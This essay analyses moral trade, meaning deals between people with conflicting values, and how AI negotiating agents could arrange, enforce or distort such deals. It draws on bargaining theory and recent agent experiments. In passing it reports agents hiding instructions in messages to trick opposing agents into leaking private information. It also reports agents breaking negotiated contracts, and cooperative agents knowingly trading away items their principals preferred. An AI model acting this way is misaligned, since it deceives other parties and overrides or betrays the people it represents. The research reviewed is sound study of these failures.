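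Agents may get better deals by being warm than by being tough. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents over matters such as jobs and rents. Colliander (2026) reports in *AI ska förhandla din lön* that warm, empathetic agents consistently did better than cold, ruthless ones. Some agents also hid instructions in their messages to try to trick their opponents into revealing private information. If such a trick got Victoria's agent to reveal that she would go up to 3 percent, Paul's agent could ask for 2.9 percent.

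A newer study may explain more about which models win. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) announces that Yale researchers compared five leading models, but doesn't name the models or the winner.

### Agents with ethical views to defend

All of these agents bargained over money, goods or services. Two other experiments gave agents ethical positions and seem to be the closest anyone has come to testing moral trade between AI systems.

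*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) reports 600 debates in which two agents argued over how a hospital should treat eight imaginary patients. A typical case had three intensive care beds, two ventilators and limited supplies of drugs, nursing and surgery. One agent could consult documents setting out an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism, egalitarianism or Rawls's view that the worst-off come first. The other either had no framework or had instructions to favour patients by characteristics such as race, age or wealth. After three rounds, each agent submitted a final plan.

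The ethical agent often failed to persuade its opponent. When it followed Rawls and faced an opponent with no framework, its final plans met 67 percent of the worst-served patient's needs on average, while its opponent's met 37 percent. Against a biased opponent, the figures were 59 percent and 6 percent. Chaki and colleagues argue that debate can produce a fairer joint result than either agent would reach alone, but the scores they report are for the agents' separate plans, which still differed widely.

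The agents also followed their assigned views poorly. On the measure meant to capture utilitarianism, which weights the care each patient gets by their chance of survival, the utilitarian agent scored 5.17. The same agent scored higher, 5.54, when its documents told it to prioritize the disadvantaged. The models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, are now old, and better ones might follow a framework more closely. But Victoria would have good reason to test whether an agent could find the best plan by her standards before letting it trade away any part of that plan.

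In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to a negotiation between two sincere moral views. They trained a model on 1,100 invented dilemmas, in which it negotiated with a copy of itself that took the opposite side. One side might be for following the rules and the other for improvising. Another model judged whether they had agreed. Training raised the rate of agreement from about 91 to 97 percent and cut the average number of rounds from 2.3 to 1.9. A separate model chose the trained model's resolutions over the untrained model's about 60 percent of the time.

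One dilemma concerns a therapist whose client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. One side wants to protect the client's confidence and the other wants to free the innocent prisoner. The trained model's answer is that the therapist should guide the client towards confessing voluntarily. This would satisfy both sides if the client agreed. If the client refused, the two sides would still disagree about whether the therapist should break the client's confidence.

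The training may have encouraged answers like this. The model received no reward when the two sides failed to agree, and when they did agree, its reward depended on how well the outcome served a third goal, Collective Agency, which combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement could mean premature compromise, and they didn't measure how well the solutions met each side's aims. Victoria's agent should walk away if Paul's side insists on 4 percent, but a model trained without reward for failed negotiations might accept.

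Neither experiment had the main features of a moral trade. The agents argued over a single decision, so they couldn't concede one issue in return for a gain on another. They had no default to compare a deal with, and no principals who could say afterwards whether they were pleased. In a better test, researchers would interview pairs of people who really disagree, let their agents bargain over several issues at once, and then ask each person to compare the result with no deal. They could use small donations, much as Anthropic used real belongings.

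### What an agent owes the weaker side

Suppose Victoria has a much better agent than Paul and could get him to change his diet for 0.3 percent of her income. She would gain 8.1 points and he would gain 0.4. Her agent's job is to get her good terms, but it is not obvious that the agent should press this hard.

Anthropic has apparently been thinking about the same problem. Colliander, relaying a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources, writes that the company has asked law firms how lawyers fight for a client while accepting that the outcome should be reasonable. It has reportedly considered having users sign a document setting out the agent's task and rules, much like a power of attorney. It is also weighing how often an agent should check with its principal, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Anthropic declined to comment.

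An agent that is generous on its own initiative gives away something that belongs to its principal. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026) describes how some of the more cooperative agents in Project Swap knowingly took books their principals had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. Few people would mind that with a book, but Victoria might mind if her agent gave an extra 1 percent of her income to be nice to Paul.

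But Victoria may have her own reasons to want a fair deal. Paul can leave at any time, and if he gains only 0.4 points, one barbecue might tempt him to quit. At the Nash figure of 1.625 percent, he would gain 11 points and have much more to lose by quitting. She might also dislike taking advantage of a friend. In either case, an agent that bargained less hard would be serving her, and the signed document would be a sensible place for her to ask for this.

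The case for protecting Paul is stronger when a deal would make him worse off. He would lose 1.2 points if his agent accepted 0.1 percent, and Victoria's agent might be fairly sure that something had gone wrong. It could ask Paul's agent to check with him before closing the deal. Victoria might then lose a very good bargain, but Paul would probably back out anyway once he realised what he had agreed to.

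Two agents could make bargaining skill matter less by agreeing on a rule for dividing the gain before they start. A platform could also give both sides the same model. In Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, compared with $18.63 when both sides had Opus. Using the same model wouldn't help people who are bad at instructing an agent, and it would require the better-off to give up an advantage they could otherwise buy. Vaccaro argues that AI negotiation in general could give skilled representation to people who could never afford it, or widen the gap if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most money.

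Anthropic's researchers suggest borrowing from the rules for human intermediaries. Colliander notes that American stockbrokers must look for the best available price and pass licensing exams. The researchers think AI agents may need a similar certificate, along with a test of whether each agent has understood its client. The test of understanding would probably help Paul more than a considerate opponent could, because Victoria's agent can hardly judge how small a donation would leave him worse off if his own agent doesn't know.

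## Making a deal trustworthy

Strangers matched by their agents could not rely on a yearly question about whether the deal is being kept, as Victoria and Paul do. Ord considers lack of trust the main practical obstacle to moral trade and distinguishes two kinds of trust. Victoria needs counterfactual trust, which is confidence that Paul was not about to become a vegetarian anyway. She also needs factual trust, which is confidence that he has stopped eating meat as he promised.

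Ordinary trade has both problems in milder forms. A shopper can look at the apples before paying, and the greengrocer would not have given them away. Ord notes that trade can be harder to arrange between friends, because a friend with an apple tree might have given the fruit for nothing. Moral traders, like vote swappers, often face the same doubt, because a stranger who would give up meat in return for a small donation may already have been thinking of doing so.

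### Why both sides are tempted to cheat

Pelc's model of two political donors shows how a deal that both sides want can still fall apart. If a Democrat gives *D* of $100 to the Democratic Party, a Republican gives *R* of $100 to the Republican Party, and the rest goes to public parks, the Democrat's payoff is:

U = γ(*D* − *R*) + α(200 − *D* − *R*)

γ again stands for partisanship and α for the value of parks. The Republican's formula is the same, but with *D* and *R* swapped and a separate γ. If γ is 2 and α is 0.5, the Democrat's payoffs are as follows.

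| | Republican gives to parks | Republican gives to the party |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat gives to parks | 100 | −150 |
| Democrat gives to the party | 250 | 0 |

Whatever the Republican does, the Democrat gets 150 more by giving to the party. The Republican is in the same position, so without enforcement both will probably cheat and each get 0 instead of 100. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The reward for cheating is 100(γ − α), so it rises to 450 if γ is 5.

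An enforced deal is worth 100 to each donor whatever their γ, so partisanship gives neither of them a reason to refuse it, contrary to Pelc's reading. The opponent's γ also doesn't appear in the Democrat's payoff, although Pelc expects a strongly partisan opponent to make the deal more attractive.

But distrust could explain why strong partisans hold back. Suppose the Democrat intends to keep the deal but thinks the Republican will cheat with probability *p*. The Democrat's expected payoff is then 100 − 250*p*, which beats no deal only if *p* is below 40 percent. If γ is 5, *p* has to be below about 18 percent. Strong partisans need more trust because they lose more if the other side cheats.

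In Pelc's second survey, conducted just before the 2024 presidential election, 78 percent of strong partisans accepted a hypothetical deal, compared with 88 percent of moderates. Describing the opponent as strongly committed made no real difference (83 percent accepted, against 82 percent when the opponent was moderate). Pelc suggests that a larger moral gain and a dislike of committed opponents cancelled each other out, but the larger gain does not follow from the model. In the first survey, distrust was the most common specific worry. It was the main concern of 27 percent of people considering a deal over party donations and 23 percent of those considering one over abortion. Better enforcement might therefore do most to attract committed partisans, who are also the most likely to donate.

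### Exaggerating to get better terms

A principal can gain by lying about their values even if everyone keeps their promises. If Victoria and Paul report their values honestly, the Nash bargaining solution has her donate 1.625 percent of her income. Suppose she tells her agent that she loses 6 points for each 1 percent she donates, when she really loses 3. The most she appears willing to donate falls from 3 to 1.5 percent, and the Nash donation falls to 0.875 percent, halfway between 1.5 and Paul's minimum of 0.25. Her true gain rises from 4.125 points to 6.375, while Paul's falls from 11 to 5.

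Paul can exaggerate too. If Victoria tripled her reported cost, she would appear willing to donate at most 1 percent. If Paul also claimed that giving up meat cost him 10 points instead of 2, he would appear to need at least 1.25 percent. Their agents would conclude that no deal was possible, although both friends would gain from any donation between 0.25 and 3 percent.

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can completely solve this problem. Their theorem concerns a buyer and a seller of a single item. Each knows only their own value for it, the two values are independent, and neither side can be sure that the buyer's is higher. A procedure would ideally meet four conditions:

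- Both sides do best by reporting their values honestly.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the deal has to put in money.
- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure can meet all four. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) applies the same general point to AI agents, which have reasons to withhold information that an efficient deal requires.

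The theorem assumes that buyer and seller value money equally. Victoria and Paul have no common scale, but the theorem still applies if they measure everything in percentages of Victoria's income. Paul's change of diet is worth 3 percent to her and is a sacrifice for him equivalent to 0.25 percent. She is the buyer, he is the seller, and her donation is the price.

The theorem matters only when there is real doubt about whether a deal exists. If everyone knew that people like Victoria would give at least 1 percent and that people like Paul would accept it, a platform could fix the donation at 1 percent and nobody would gain by lying. Even when there is doubt, traders may still get most of the gain. In the standard example, the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the best possible procedure captures 27/32 of the available gain, or about 84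 percent. It misses only deals in which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by less than a quarter, and those deals offer little gain.

Outside money can also remove the incentive to lie. Suppose Victoria donates only the minimum that Paul reports, and Paul's charities receive the maximum that Victoria reports. Neither can then improve their own terms by lying. But Victoria would donate 0.25 percent of her income and the charities would be owed 3 percent, so someone else would have to supply the difference. A foundation might be willing to, but Paul would gain nothing from this if it was going to give the same charities that money anyway.

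AI agents might weaken the theorem's assumption that neither side can check what the other says about its values. If an agent could prove that it had accurately reported everything it knew, its principal could no longer have it bluff, but could still lie to it, as Victoria did about the cost of donating.

Agents also sometimes misstate what something is worth to them when they gain nothing by it. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran auctions in which the best strategy was to bid exactly what the item was worth. One model did so in all 30 trials and another in only 3.3 percent of them, although its bids were close and the right bidder always won. Errors of that size would rarely spoil a moral trade. An agent's uncertainty about its principal's values is probably a bigger problem, which this experiment didn't test because the models were told what the item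 was worth.

### Repetition, receipts and deposits

Ord suggests that people who can check on each other should make deals they can renew. Suppose the two political donors can renew their deal every year and that cheating once ends it for good. Keeping the deal brings 100 a year, while cheating brings 250 once and nothing afterwards. If the chance of another round is always *c*, keeping the deal is worth 100/(1 − *c*) in total, which is at least 250 when *c* is 60 percent or more. If γ is 5, *c* has to be at least about 82 percent. A donor who cares only about this year's election has no such reason to keep the deal.

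This works only if the other side finds out about the cheating. Ord suggests asking to see donation receipts at the end of the tax year, which would suit Victoria's side of the deal. It would not be enough for Rebecca and Christopher, the colleagues who redirected their gun campaign donations to Oxfam. A receipt can show that Christopher gave $1,000 to Oxfam, but it can't rule out that he gave another $1,000 to gun control from a different account. Paul's promise not to eat meat is hard to verify for the same reason. With his permission, an agent could check his grocery bills and tell Victoria only whether they included meat, but it wouldn't see what he ate at a barbecue.

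If cheating is hard to detect, the penalty has to be larger. In Ord's simplest proposal, both sides put money in escrow with a third party, and anyone who breaks the deal loses their deposit. In Pelc's model with γ at 2, the Democrat gains 150 points by cheating. Suppose a cheat's deposit goes to the parks, and the Democrat would otherwise have given it to the party. The Democrat then loses 1.5 points for each dollar forfeited, so a deposit of $100 cancels the gain if cheating is always detected. If it is detected one time in ten, the deposit has to be $1,000, which is a lot to tie up for a $100 donation.

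The deposit could be smaller if it went to the Republicans. The Democrat would then lose 4 points for each dollar forfeited, and $375 would be enough even with a one-in-ten chance of detection. But the Republican would have a reason to make false accusations, so the two would need a referee they both trusted.

A court could serve as that referee for some deals. As Ord points out, the law doesn't force an actor to make a film after signing a contract, but the actor may have to pay for pulling out. Paul could agree to pay if he ate meat. However, courts usually base such payments on financial loss, and Victoria would lose no money if Paul broke the deal. The contract would therefore have to name a sum in advance, and courts in common-law countries can refuse to enforce a sum they regard as a penalty. Ord thinks customs and laws might adapt if moral trade became popular, so that people could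 trade without a written contract, as they do when they buy vegetables.

Software can enforce some deals without a court. In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, an interview published by the British research agency ARIA, Samuele Marro describes agents that negotiated agreements and wrote them as smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out their terms automatically. A smart contract could release Victoria's donation every month, but it would still depend on someone to report what Paul ate.

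The timing of payments matters too. If Victoria gave a year's donations in January, Paul could ask for more in February. Economists call this the hold-up problem. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested a type of contract that had encouraged people to invest when it was used in an earlier experiment. The contract did not protect the investment when two AI agents played the same roles. Monthly donations would be safer for Victoria, since she could stop as soon as Paul did.

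### How AI agents behave when cheating pays

These precautions would matter less if AI agents kept their promises. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on this with games called MoralSim. In each game, the model could do the right thing or make more money. For example, two business partners had signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully and pool them, but each could gain by hiding some. Other games were about users' privacy and a polluting household cleaner. The researchers didn't tell the models what goal to pursue.

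The models' rates of moral behaviour ranged from 7.9 percent for Qwen-3-235B to 76.3 percent for GPT-4o-mini. Every model cooperated more when the game had a moral setting than when the same game had a neutral one. GPT-4o's rate rose from 20 to 68 percent. Most models behaved best in the game with the signed contract, which is encouraging for moral trade. Every model behaved worse when a low payoff could end the game early.

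These models are now old, but newer ones don't seem to cooperate more readily when told to win. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, most of them more recent, in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, and told each to maximise its own points. The newer models nearly always defected. The researchers then added different remedies and measured how much of the possible gain from full cooperation the models achieved.

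| Remedy | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| New partners, with their recent behaviour visible | 32% |
| New partners, with their earlier partners' behaviour also visible | 23% |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 70% |
| A binding contract with payments between players | 80% |

In theory, nearly all of these remedies can support full cooperation, so the differences come from how the models used them. Reputation did surprisingly badly. Models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. This is a bad sign for a network in which strangers' agents trade once and rely on ratings. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most, repetition, mediation and contracts all led to nearly full cooperation.

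Payments between players are less straightforward in moral trade, because a point taken from one side isn't worth a point to the other. The experiment also enforced its contracts perfectly, as did *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), which used a board game where players needed each other's coloured chips to reach a goal. Agents did better with contracts they had negotiated themselves than with ordinary trading. Some of these contracts were code that moved the chips automatically. For others, a separate model reread the negotiation at every turn and checked whether the agreement covered the move. Code would suit Victoria's donations, while a separate model could judge whether soup made with chicken stock breaks Paul's promise.

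Without automatic enforcement, agents often break their contracts. Sajja and colleagues had pairs of agents negotiate a catering contract and carry it out over several weeks, with uncertain prices and some food spoiling. With cooperative partners, the agents broke their agreements in 16 to 90 percent of runs, even when the terms were easy to meet. Telling them not to, or adding institutional incentives, cut this to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, but the agents earned considerably less.

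The agents also rarely planned for surprises unless the researchers prompted them to. In one very uncertain setting, only three of nine pairs of models negotiated a contract that would benefit both sides. A moral trade that lasts for years would need clauses for surprises such as Victoria losing her job or Paul's doctor telling him to eat meat.

The agents discussed so far pursue points or profit. An agent working for someone with strong moral views may have a better excuse for cheating. Ord points out that under most forms of consequentialism (the view that acts are right or wrong because of their results), it would be wrong to keep one's side of a deal if nobody can enforce it and there is no reputation to lose. An agent that followed such a view faithfully would accept Paul's change of diet and then keep Victoria's money for the animals. People who think it is always wrong to break a promise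 make safer partners, but anyone can claim to hold that view.

### Agents that the other side can inspect

Victoria could tell her agent never to break a promise. That would help her get a deal only if Paul knew about the instruction and knew she couldn't withdraw it. If his agent could inspect hers and see that it couldn't cheat, he wouldn't have to take her word.

Such agents might be bad for the people who use them. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) studies this in a mathematical model where strangers meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma once. Some players are selfish. The others are conditional cooperators, who prefer to cooperate if they expect the other player to. Players can't tell which type a stranger is, but they can see which AI agent the stranger is using. A "moral" agent can only cooperate, while an unconstrained one can cooperate or defect.

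In Ao and Wu's numerical example, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Conditional cooperators also get a moral benefit worth 3 when both sides cooperate. Without AI, they cooperate only if at least half the population is like them. With moral agents available, some of them start to cooperate once they make up more than a sixth of the population. If they make up a third, then in the model 60 percent of them use a moral agent, and the rest cooperate whenever they meet one.

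But selfish players can cheat anyone with a moral agent. When a third of the population are conditional cooperators, selfish players earn 1.8 on average, while conditional cooperators earn 1.16, not counting the moral benefit. Ao and Wu assume that whichever type earns more gradually becomes more common. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls towards a sixth, and the use of moral agents falls towards zero. The decline stops sooner if people can't always see which agent a stranger is using, and goes further if the constraint occasionally fails.

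The result changes if players can refuse to play after seeing the other side's agent. One possible outcome is that everyone, including the selfish, uses a moral agent and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Then nobody is exploited and the conditional cooperators stop declining. Other outcomes still favour the selfish, and the model doesn't predict which will occur.

Moral trade is voluntary, so this version is more relevant. The assumption about earnings also fits moral trade poorly. If a stranger cheated Victoria, she would be very unlikely to stop caring about animals, but she might well stop trading, which would be nearly as bad for a network that depended on people like her.

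A principal can avoid exploitation more directly by using an agent that cooperates only with agents bound in the same way. Ao and Wu credit the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz with a version of this idea from 2004, in which players submit programs that can read each other's code. Suppose each political donor submits a program that gives $100 to parks if the other program is identical, and otherwise gives it to the donor's own party. If both submit this program, each gets 100. If the Democrat submits anything else, the Republican's program gives to the Republican Party, and the Democrat gets 0 at best. Neither donor gains by switching programs, even though they play only once.

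Requiring identical programs is fragile, since an extra space in one of them could ruin the deal. In later versions, including work by Cooper and colleagues in 2025, each program simulates the other instead. Two programs could simulate each other forever, so one solution is for each to have a small probability at every step of cooperating without simulating, which eventually ends the loop.

Language models are much harder to inspect than these programs, because nobody can tell from a model's billions of numerical weights whether it will keep a deal. Inspecting Victoria's whole agent would also reveal that she is willing to go up to 3 percent. It would be more sensible to keep the negotiator private and let Paul's agent read only a short program that controls the donations. Existing standards don't provide for this. Ao and Wu note that under the Agent2Agent protocol, agents publish a card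 listing their provider, version and capabilities, but the card doesn't certify what an agent is unable to do.

ARIA is funding work on such tools through a £49.8 million programme, according to its *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026). In the programme's thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), ARIA hopes that agents will be able to inspect each other's code, bind themselves to future actions and prove claims without revealing the details. It proposes to start even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents, because it thinks researchers can work on coordination separately from intelligence and alignment. Secure hardware can already do some of this, but according to the thesis, its guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, which is still impractical for many uses.

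The programme will also test agents against adversaries. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust* web page, agents will run small organisations in a physical space in the UK from early 2027, selling real products and services, while other teams earn rewards for finding weaknesses. This should give much better evidence about security than a board game can. It will provide less evidence about promises like Paul's, because a constraint on an agent doesn't bind its principal. Rebecca's agent might be unable to give money to the gun rights campaign, but she could still donate to it directly.

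### Whether it would have happened anyway

None of these remedies provides counterfactual trust. Ord argues that long deals make this trust harder to establish, because it is harder to say what Paul would be eating in ten years' time without the deal. He recommends deals of about a year at most, between friends or people whose word others have reason to believe.

Victoria could also account for the risk in her offer. If there is a 25 percent chance that Paul would have given up meat anyway, his promise is worth an average of 6.75 points to her instead of 9, and her limit falls from 3 to 2.25 percent. If the chance is 50 percent, her limit is 1.5 percent. That is still well above Paul's minimum, so a deal can still be possible despite serious doubt when the two sides value things very differently.

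But looking for the cheapest partner would be a mistake. Suppose half the people who answer Victoria's offer are about to become vegetarians anyway and would accept any donation, while the other half need at least 0.25 percent. If she offers 0.1 percent, only the first group will accept, and she will get nothing in return. An agent that searched thousands of strangers for the lowest price would tend to find people in the first group.

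An agent might do better by asking Paul's agent what Paul would have done without the deal. Paul's agent may have read his messages and seen his shopping, so it could know that he has been looking up lentil recipes or has just started dating a vegetarian. It could then report, for example, a 10 percent chance that he would have given up meat this year anyway. Paul might not be able to estimate this as well.

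Victoria would need some reason to believe the estimate. If a network left some willing traders unmatched, as Coppock's experiment did, it could compare agents' forecasts with what those traders did. If an agent gave 500 of them a 10 percent chance of becoming vegetarians and 200 did, other agents would learn to ignore its forecasts. The network would lose some good deals by leaving people unmatched, and it would have to rely on them to report their diets honestly.

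Paul's agent would also have a conflict of interest, because admitting that he was about to give up meat could lose him the deal. An agent that worked for neither side could make the forecast instead. But if Paul knew that it would read his messages before anyone made him an offer, he could still mislead it by writing to his friends about how much he loved steak.

Privacy is the greater difficulty. The best evidence about whether Paul will give up meat could be a new relationship, a religious conversion or a doctor's warning about his heart. Even if Victoria saw only the probability that he will, she might guess which it was. Paul's friends also never agreed to let anyone analyse the messages they sent him.

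The tools in ARIA's thesis would help with part of this. In two of its examples, a citizen lets a researcher verify something about their health record without handing the record over, and a lender proves that it has deleted a customer's financial history. A forecasting agent could similarly prove that it had run an agreed program on Paul's messages, reveal only the result and then delete its copies. It could not prove that the messages were complete or that the forecast was right.

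Paul could refuse the forecast, but that might count against him. People with nothing to hide would have a reason to accept it, since it would get them better terms, and Victoria's agent would then become more suspicious of those who refused. Suppose Paul had no intention of giving up meat without a deal, and a forecast would lower Victoria's estimate of the chance that he would from 50 percent to 10. Under the Nash solution, her donation would rise from 0.875 to 1.475 percent of her income. Paul would therefore lose 4.8 points by keeping his messages private, more than twice what he loses by giving up meat.

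## Threats and harms created to be bought off

An agent that can prove it will keep a promise can also prove it will carry out a threat. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares a lot about animal mistreatment and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will spend on things he doesn't value.

Suppose Alice would lose 1 point in time and money by hurting the animals, and Bob would count their suffering as a loss of 50. The payment she demands would gain her 5 points and lose him 10. If she can't commit to carrying out her threat, Bob can ignore it, because once he refuses, she would only lose a point by going ahead. But if she has an agent that will automatically hurt the animals if he refuses, he must choose between losing 10 points and losing 50, and either way he is worse off than if Alice had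 never existed.

Once Alice is bound, paying her leaves Bob 40 points better off than the default, so an agent that only compared each proposal with the default would advise him to pay. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* adds that groups might modify themselves to produce what others regard as bad, so a threatener might not need a contract. Alice needs to know what Bob cares about, but his agent would have to reveal some of that to find him any trades.

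### Telling an offer from a threat

Philosophers usually define a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they accept. Both definitions need a baseline to compare the result with.

Suppose a logger is about to cut down a forest for a profit of $10,000. Nadia, a conservationist, would pay up to $15,000 to save it, and the logger asks her for $12,000 to leave it standing. A second logger owns a forest that would cost more to cut than the timber is worth. He hires a crew anyway, signs a contract to start in May, and asks Nadia for $12,000 to cancel. Most people would probably call the first proposal an offer and the second a threat.

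The philosopher Robert Nozick compared a proposal with the normal course of events, according to *Coercion* (2026), an ethics handout. This gives the expected answers here, because only the first forest was going to fall. But what counts as normal can change. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, yet he is only making them a poorer offer. Harry Frankfurt therefore proposed comparing the result with what would happen if the person making the proposal were absent. Without the merchant, the customers would have no goods, so he is still making an offer.

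Frankfurt's baseline works badly for the loggers. Without them, both forests would stand if nobody else wanted the timber, so both proposals would be threats. Paul's proposal would also be a threat as far as animals are concerned, since fewer of them would suffer if he didn't exist. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves count paying to free a caged bird, or buying Amazonian land to save it from deforestation, as good bargains, although the buyer might wish the seller had never been there. So Alice's proposal can't be a threat merely because Bob would be better off without her.

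Nozick's baseline also favours people who do harm regularly. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* retells his case of an owner who regularly beats a slave and proposes to stop if the slave does something in return. Because the beatings are the normal course of events, the proposal counts as an offer. By the same reasoning, if Alice mistreated animals every day for a year, her proposal to stop in return for something would also count as an offer.

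A moral baseline avoids this result. The owner must not beat the slave anyway, so demanding something in return for not beating him is a threat. But moral traders disagree about what people must not do. Nadia may think that nobody has a right to cut down an old forest, while the logger thinks an owner may do so. Victoria may think that Paul is already obliged to stop eating meat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* discusses the philosopher Michael Gorr's account, on which it is coercive to charge people for giving up a habit of yours that they severely disapprove of, even watching television. If that were right, much moral trade would be coercive.

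For an agent deciding what to pay for, the most useful baseline is probably what the other side would do if nobody could ever pay them to change. The first logger would cut down the forest, and Paul would eat meat because it is convenient, so both are making offers. The second logger would leave his forest alone, and Alice would leave the animals alone, so both are making threats. The test doesn't classify a slave owner who enjoys the beatings as making a threat, and it isn't meant to settle every moral question about a deal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer thought that several baselines are useful and that the right one depends on the question.

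The test is hard to apply because it requires the same kind of evidence as counterfactual trust. Nadia's agent could look up timber prices to see whether logging would be profitable, but it would have a harder time checking whether someone who claimed to enjoy steak really did.

### Taking up meat to be paid to stop

Some people might create a harm without threatening anyone. Ord's example is a man who thinks animals don't matter and starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Ord compares this to the way insurance makes people more careless, and accepts that it could destroy much of the value of moral trade in some areas. But he doesn't expect it to make things worse overall, because buyers who strongly believed their offers were doing harm would stop making them.

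That reply works if each buyer can do some good by stopping alone. Suppose Victoria and Hana, another animal advocate, each pay one person to give up meat. Each deal costs the buyer 3 points and spares animals worth 9 points to both women, but the offer also tempts other people to take up meat, which does 10 points of harm. Each deal then does more harm than good, so either woman would stop whatever the other did.

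Now suppose one known buyer is enough to attract all the opportunists, who do 20 points of harm in total. If both women pay, each ends up 5 points worse off than if nobody had paid (18 − 20 − 3). But if Victoria stops paying and Hana continues, Victoria ends up 11 points worse off (9 − 20), because the opportunists remain and she has lost her own deal. Each therefore has a reason to keep paying as long as the other does, even though both would be better off if they both stopped.

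A public marketplace could fall between these two cases. A few deals might spread the news that meat-eaters can get paid, but more deals would improve each opportunist's chances of being paid. Ord's reply is therefore weakest when many buyers act separately. Agents could help by arranging for the buyers to stop buying at the same time, each on condition that the others do too.

Buyers would also have to notice the harm and care about it. Someone who pays to free a caged bird may enjoy watching it fly away and never ask whether the seller will use the money to catch two more. Victoria would want to know, because she cares about animals everywhere.

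Victoria could pay only people who were already eating meat before she announced her offer. This would work well at first, but people who expected more offers could start eating meat early to build up a record. Many opportunists would presumably find it easier to lie about their diet than to change it, which would waste Victoria's money but wouldn't hurt any animals.

### Why rare threats could do so much damage

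Alice can threaten Bob simply because he cares about animals. He never made her an offer, so he can't protect himself by withdrawing one. If he pays, he loses money he could have spent on animals, and if he refuses and she goes ahead, the animals suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a small risk of such threats being carried out could cancel much of the benefit of a world where groups with different values bargain.

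Their main reason is that many moral views give more weight to bad things than to good ones. Suppose people spend 98 percent of resources on good things and 2 percent on carrying out threats. If each percent spent on good things adds 1 point and each percent spent on threats subtracts 1, the total is 96. If each percent spent on threats subtracts 50 instead, the total is −2.

A view can lead to this result even if it doesn't give suffering more weight than happiness. On some views, the total value of good things has a ceiling, while bad things can add up without limit. It may also take fewer resources to produce something terrible than to produce enough good to make up for it. A threatener would have reason to look for harms that are easy to cause and dreadful to the victim.

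Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others. Such people could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that preventing such threats is worth a lot of effort and some sacrifice, though they say they have not studied the problem closely. Little public research on it exists, partly because writing about threats could give people ideas.

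### Refusing to pay and banning threats

Bob could adopt a policy of never paying. If Alice believed him before she committed to the threat, she would gain nothing by making it. An AI agent might make the policy more credible, since Bob could give it instructions that he couldn't change under pressure.

Bob's policy of refusing to pay fails if Alice doesn't know about it, doesn't believe it, or has already committed herself. Suppose she would certainly threaten him if he were willing to pay, and he would lose 10 points by paying. If he considers the cruelty 50 points bad, and the chance that she hurts the animals despite his policy is *q*, he expects to lose 50*q* by refusing. Refusing is better only if *q* is below 20 percent. If he considered the cruelty 500 points bad, *q* would have to be below 2 percent. Refusing would therefore be hardest for the people with the most to fear from threats.

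Refusal can also provoke retaliation. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Tobias Baumann warns that threateners might punish people who adopt such a policy, to discourage others from doing the same. The punishment would target whatever the victim really cared about. An agent also has to recognise a threat before it can refuse one, which Baumann thinks is difficult. If it turned down everyone who asked for money to stop doing something, it would turn down Paul and the first logger as well as Alice.

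If threats were illegal, the target of a threat would not have to rely only on refusing to pay. Existing laws against blackmail and animal cruelty already cover some of the crudest cases. A broader ban would need a legal test for whether, for example, a logger really meant to sell timber or only wanted to be paid to stop cutting, and courts would have to enforce it against agents in other countries. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a legal system that could reliably prevent such threats would be stable and acceptable to everyone. People who care about little that others can damage would have the least reason to support it. Banning the harmful act itself would be simpler, but moral trade mostly concerns acts that some people see nothing wrong with.

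### Surrogate goals

Another defence is to assume that threats will happen and try to make them harmless. Bob could instruct his agent to consider Alice burning $100 just as bad as her spending it on hurting animals. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead and be just as likely to get paid. If Bob's agent refused to pay and she carried out the threat, no animal would suffer.

This is called a surrogate goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann published it and coined the term in 2017. Baumann's example is an agent that comes to care intensely that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across ever exists. Such spheres don't occur naturally, so the new goal wouldn't distract the agent from its other work.

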